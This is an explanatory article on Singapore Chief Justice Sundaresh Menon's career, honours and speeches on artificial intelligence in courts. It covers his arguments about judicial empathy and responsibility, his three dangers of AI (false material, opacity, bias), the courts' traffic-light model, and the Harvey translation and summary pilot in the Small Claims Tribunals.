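Menon has pursued these ideas through several international bodies. He served on the International Chamber of Commerce's governing body for dispute resolution from 2021 to March 2024, according to Singapore Courts' *Biography*. He is also active in the Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts, which began in 2017 on the initiative of Lord Thomas, then England's most senior judge. In an October 2022 speech published by Singapore Courts, Menon urged the forum to form official ties with arbitration and mediation bodies.

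Menon was president of the ASEAN Law Association, a regional body for the legal profession in South-East Asia, from 2018 to 2023. He had chaired its Singapore branch for the previous six years and now does so again, according to the association's *The Honourable the Chief Justice of Singapore Sundaresh Menon*. He has lectured at least twice at China's National Judges College, most recently in *Transnational Commercial Law and the Development of the Modern-Day lex mercatoria* (2023). Singapore and India held a joint conference on technology in 2024. Singapore's Supreme Court has agreements with several foreign courts under which one court can ask another about points of the other's law, so judges don't have to choose between rival experts on foreign law.

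In the Bahrain lecture, Menon had hoped that commercial justice might inspire wider cooperation on problems such as climate change. He was more cautious at the courts' bicentenary dinner on 26 November 2026, where the audience included visiting chief justices. Tham reported him as saying that judicial cooperation "will not resolve the geopolitical tensions of our age". He claimed only that it lets judges learn from one another and build trust, and helps preserve a world in which people settle disputes peacefully and by law.

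### Honours

Menon is an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that works to clarify and improve the law. He is also an honorary bencher of the Inner Temple, one of the four societies to which English barristers belong. The University of Western Australia gave him an honorary doctorate in 2022 for his services to the law, and the National University of Singapore gave him one two years later for his work as a lawyer and judge. In 2024 he also received the White & Case Distinguished Jessup Alumni Award, which honours former participants in the Jessup competition, an international law contest for students.

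In August 2026 Singapore awarded Menon the Order of Temasek (With Distinction), its highest civilian honour. According to The Star's *Singapore's Chief Justice, former head of Council of Presidential Advisers* (2026), he received it for modernising the administration of justice, strengthening the courts as institutions and reinforcing public confidence in the rule of law. Menon said the award honoured everyone who had worked to strengthen the judiciary, and called Singapore's legal system "the work of many hands". The Star's article and Tabla!'s *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Receives Top National Day Honours* (2026) both gave his age as 62, but he was 64.

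## How did AI enter his speeches, and what does he argue?

Menon came to AI through an older concern about the cost and difficulty of going to court. In 2019 he gave a lecture, *Technology and the Changing Face of Justice*, at a conference on alternatives to litigation. He cited it in *Evolving Conceptions of the Rule of Law* (2026) for its account of what keeps people from getting justice: distance, lack of money, and not knowing that the law can help.

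His Goff Lecture of November 2021 was about the growing complexity of disputes. People now produce so many emails, messages and recordings that these can hide the real issue. In one case before his court, on the manufacture of synthetic diamonds, the judges needed a tutorial lasting three half-days before they could apply the law. He later gave complexity as one of his main reasons for wanting AI in the courts, since a program can sort through more documents than a judge can read. In Mumbai in September 2024, he made a similar case for using AI in arbitration, according to Bar and Bench's *AI can make arbitration efficient and cost-effective*.

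He was cautious about AI at first. On 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, he told a sentencing conference that Singapore's criminal courts were unlikely to use AI in sentencing for some time, because the practice was still contentious (The Star's *S'pore not likely to use AI in sentencing in foreseeable future*). He was more hopeful about simpler civil cases, where he thought AI could help people get justice.

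Much of Menon's later argument comes from two speeches he gave in 2023. In Paris in May, he discussed whether a machine could have empathy or only mimic it, and the biases that AI tools can pick up from their data. In August, he told new lawyers that AI tools, unlike them, have no professional ethics. He also warned them about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer because it looks scientific.

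### The New Delhi argument

Menon gave a speech titled *Judicial Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in New Delhi on 13 April 2024. He opened with *Frankenstein* and the "technological singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human understanding and control. He then turned to a narrower idea from legal scholarship, a "legal singularity" at which machines would be at least as good as human lawyers and judges at solving legal problems. He said that we were not there yet and that most of his audience might hope never to be, but that AI would only become more capable. He did not discuss how people might lose control of AI or how they could prevent it. He used the singularity to introduce his main question, which was what should stay the same in judging as AI improves.

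His first premise is that judges need empathy, because people must feel that the court has heard them. This matters most in family cases, where there is often no single correct answer and the judge has to find the underlying problem. Menon thought a machine might mimic empathy but was unlikely to have it or convey it. He cited an experiment in which each person watched one of four clips of an invented criminal trial. The judge was either a human or a humanoid robot, and either compassionate or detached. Viewers found the human judge significantly more empathetic. But the researchers gave the robot a mechanical voice, so the result may not apply to a system that sounds natural.

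Menon's second premise is that the people who apply criminal law should generally share their society's moral outlook, because that law expresses what the society is committed to defending. He also cited James Allsop, a former chief justice of the Federal Court of Australia, who argues that people are loyal to a justice system partly because a judge has taken the trouble to examine their dispute and has treated them with dignity. Menon said that a machine could not simulate this, "at least as far as I know".

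His last premise concerns evaluative judgment. Judges weigh considerations that have no common scale and decide whether a case is unusual enough to be an exception. Sometimes they must choose between equally plausible readings of the law, or abandon an old rule. Menon argued that such choices are about how the law should develop, and that applying existing knowledge mechanically cannot settle them.

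He concluded that AI was a long way from replacing judges but could be a very useful assistant, and he named three dangers. One was that generative AI can invent convincing but false material. He later gave the example of an Indian trial judge who relied on several precedents that did not exist. A judge who knows the subject is better protected. The English judge Colin Birss once had ChatGPT summarise an area of law for a judgment, but he knew the area well enough to tell that the summary was acceptable.

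The next danger is opacity, because a judge who cannot explain what a tool contributed cannot fully explain the decision, and the losing side cannot properly challenge it. The tool may also be biased. Menon cited COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending, which was more likely to mislabel black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk.

The broadest danger is that judges give up the human part of their work, which Allsop calls "the human becoming the machine". Menon argues that judges should respond by spending the time AI saves them on tasks that need a person.

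The other half of the speech is about people who never reach a court. The World Justice Project, a research and advocacy organisation, estimated in 2019 that 5.1 billion people had unmet justice needs. There will never be enough lawyers and judges for them all, but many of their problems are simple, such as a quarrel with a neighbour over noise. AI could explain to both neighbours their legal position before the quarrel becomes a legal dispute. It could also guide people through making a will. Menon compared this to Google Maps, which solved the problem in a new way instead of imitating the paper map.

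In *Judicial Leadership* (2025), Menon said that five to six billion people have no meaningful access to law or justice. That is a stronger claim than saying they have unmet legal needs, though his argument would hold even if the number were much smaller. He is less convincing on the worry that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor. He replied that the gap is already a crisis and demands a new approach, but AI could still widen it. Justice Aidan Xu, the judge in charge of innovation, gave a more practical answer in *Technology in the Singapore Judiciary* (2026). He said that even in Singapore some people struggle with the courts' digital services, so the courts have had to provide counters where staff help in person.

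### What AI can do and who may judge

Several of these premises are claims about what AI can do, which may date quickly, as Menon knows. In New Delhi he quoted the legal futurist Richard Susskind's remark that today's systems are the worst they will ever be. By November 2025 he was citing AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. According to *Grand Justice*, a report from the Singapore Corporate Counsel Association, he still told corporate lawyers in April 2026 that what looks like legal reasoning may only be plausible text built from patterns. If his case depended on that claim, it would weaken as models improved.

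The argument from opacity is also open to question, because human judges cannot fully inspect their own minds either. Menon himself has suggested that AI could reveal their unconscious biases by analysing their decisions.

His claims about who may legitimately judge are more durable. In the September 2026 lecture he mainly stressed responsibility. He argued that AI may help to find, organise and test material, but judges must answer for their decisions, lawyers for what they submit, and institutions for the systems they choose to use. By giving reasons, judges account to the public for how they use judicial power. Menon added that it is not enough for a human to be involved "in a formal way". A judge who signs whatever the system produces would not meet that standard, even if the output were good.

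Some senior judges are more enthusiastic. In an August lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), England's Master of the Rolls, one of the country's most senior judges, argued that lawyers and judges "have no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace and adopt" AI. Inner Temple Library's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) quotes him predicting that AI will enter every aspect of judges' work and deliver justice more quickly and at more proportionate cost. Neither passage responds to Menon, but together they suggest an objection to him. If AI makes justice quicker and cheaper, caution about using it hurts the people he most wants to help.

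Menon can reply that he accepts AI as an assistant and that speed does not determine who should be responsible. That reply is more convincing for a murder trial than for a parking fine. India's virtual courts have processed tens of millions of traffic cases through an automated system that does not require a judge or motorist to be present. If people accept that, a legitimate decision does not always need a judge's individual attention. Menon allowed for this in New Delhi when he said that AI should not replace aspects of judging "at least in certain fields", giving guilt, punishment and the care of children as examples.

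Menon also accepts that how a court uses AI may depend on its caseload. In November 2025 he visited a court in Shenzhen where about a hundred judges and about a dozen engineers had broken the judge's task into small parts. Their system extracts the facts, issues and submissions of a case and presents possible ways to resolve it. Menon found it "most impressive", and said that courts with huge caseloads, such as China's and India's, could not insist on ideal processes. Courts with fewer cases might need AI much less. The Shenzhen system is consistent with Menon's principle because the judge still decides, but a judge with a huge caseload may have little time to do more than approve what the system suggests.

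Menon announced that his next lecture, in Brisbane in October 2026, would be entirely about the lines and limits of AI in the justice system. He was still stressing the importance of human judgment at the end of that month, according to Thailand Business News' *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026).

### Rules for court users and the traffic light model

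In New Delhi, Menon had said that guidance on AI in court was urgently needed, and praised New Zealand's. Singapore's courts issued a guide for court users later that year, but it was much less detailed than those of many other countries. It mainly reminds people that they are responsible for every document they file, whatever help they had preparing it. They must check AI-assisted submissions against the sources, and asking another AI to check them does not count, as Chang (2026) explained in *Red, amber or green*.

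Menon said that he and Xu had felt some pressure to be more prescriptive but had decided against it for three reasons. The technology was changing so fast that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The courts could not enforce a duty to disclose AI use, because they could not check every document and might not be able to detect it reliably. And people should be responsible for what they file, whether a person or a machine helped them. He returned to the problem of enforcement in an interview of 22 May 2026, pointing out that AI is now built into ordinary software such as Microsoft Word (Lum, 2026, *Singapore courts now in an 'era of truth decay'*).

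The last reason is sound but does not rule out disclosure, since people could be responsible for a document and also have to say how they made it. The enforcement argument is better, because honest users would comply and careless ones would not. The guide's weakness is that it sets the same requirements for everyone. A lawyer can look up a precedent and see whether it supports the argument, while a person without a lawyer may not know where to start. Any court user can find judgments and legislation with Pair Search, a free-text research tool the courts built with the government's technology agency, but they still have to understand what they find.

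In the May interview, Menon described the courts' traffic light model for their own use of AI. Red covers uses the courts are not considering, such as having AI decide cases or predict results. Amber covers uses under cautious evaluation, such as helping people without lawyers present their arguments more clearly. Green includes translating and summarising documents in the Small Claims Tribunals. The month before, Xu said that AI may help judges read and digest material, but that the courts have not used it to weigh evidence, apply the law to the facts or exercise discretion.

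The boundary of the red category is less clear than the model suggests, because an assessment of how a claim is likely to end is hard to distinguish from a prediction. Xu also said that the courts were exploring automatic first assessments of some disputes, "whether by AI or by rules driven by data". Parties who were satisfied with the assessment could stop there, and the others could go to a judge. Menon had said in 2025 that it was easy to imagine AI giving non-binding evaluations on a large scale.

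One option is to use fixed rules instead of AI. The courts have done this since 2020 with an online simulator for motor accident claims, which estimates who is liable and for how much. Its designers based it on a published guide to typical accidents, so anyone can trace how it reaches a result. Another option would be to allow an assessment if the parties can reject it. But people who cannot afford to continue may accept a poor assessment, which would then decide their case.

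### Harvey and the Small Claims Tribunals

The main test of the green category is a project with Harvey, an American legal AI company. Menon and a colleague met its founder, Winston Weinberg, in New York on 23 May 2023, and the courts signed an agreement with the company on 23 August. The courts chose to try the tools in the Small Claims Tribunals, which do not allow lawyers. People there often file many documents, photographs and social media messages that neither the other side nor the tribunal can easily follow. The tribunals also handle many similar cases, so the courts could test the tools in a controlled setting before using them elsewhere.

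The developers began with translation because language is often the first difficulty in a country with four official languages, and AI was already good at translating. Menon said in January 2026 that the courts had introduced on-demand translation of court documents between late 2024 and March 2025. The courts added case summaries in the last quarter of 2025, first for the magistrates who decide the claims and then for the parties. The summaries are meant to help people understand the case against them and prepare an answer.

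Xu said the courts have to manage the risks that the AI may invent things and that people may mistake its output for guidance from the tribunal, so the magistrates must stay in control. Summaries need more caution than their green label implies. Even if a magistrate uses AI only to summarise, a summary that leaves out a crucial message may lead to a wrong decision.

In the May interview Menon said translation and summaries had proved useful. He and Xu have described what the tools do but have given no figures for how many people use them or how often they make mistakes, so it is hard to judge their usefulness. The courts did count the use of the motor accident simulator, which ran more than 13,000 simulations in its first year and a half. Error rates would matter more than usage figures, especially for translations, because someone who needs a translation usually cannot check it against the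 original.

The project has moved slowly, taking more than a year to get from the agreement to the first service. Live transcription has taken even longer. Menon said in April 2024 that Singapore would introduce an AI system for it, and two years later Xu said the courts were still testing its reliability. By then the Indian state of Kerala had made AI transcription compulsory in its trial courts.

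### The skills needed to check AI

In 2026 Menon spoke increasingly about how AI affects lawyers themselves. At the opening of the legal year in January, he warned that AI could weaken basic skills such as research, analysis, drafting and reasoning, because it takes over the work through which lawyers learn them. He expected some loss of skill, which he said might even affect lawyers' ability to check what AI produces.

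This is a serious problem for his policy, because the court guide works only if lawyers can recognise a false precedent or a bad argument. His account of responsibility also depends on people being able to judge the AI work they answer for. A lawyer who has never done legal research without AI might follow the guide fully, open every cited case and still not see that one does not support the point.

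He returned to the subject twice in April. In his speech to corporate lawyers on the 9th, he said that AI can most easily replace the routine work on which juniors build their instincts, and cited a survey in which loss of skills was the profession's greatest worry about AI. Later that month he asked 129 newly admitted lawyers how firms could redesign their work so that juniors still develop judgment, according to Batam News Asia (2026). But he has also called AI a "teammate", and the Singapore Academy of Law has built it into LawNet, its research service, which answers questions in ordinary language and links to the primary sources.

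Menon's main remedy is for senior lawyers to have juniors practise basic skills without AI and give them structured feedback. This is sensible but expensive, because a firm would be paying juniors to do work that AI can do in minutes, and clients are unlikely to want to cover the extra cost. Menon also told the corporate lawyers that nearly two-thirds of in-house lawyers expect to rely less on outside firms, especially for routine work. If they do, the firms would lose much of the work that used to pay for training juniors.
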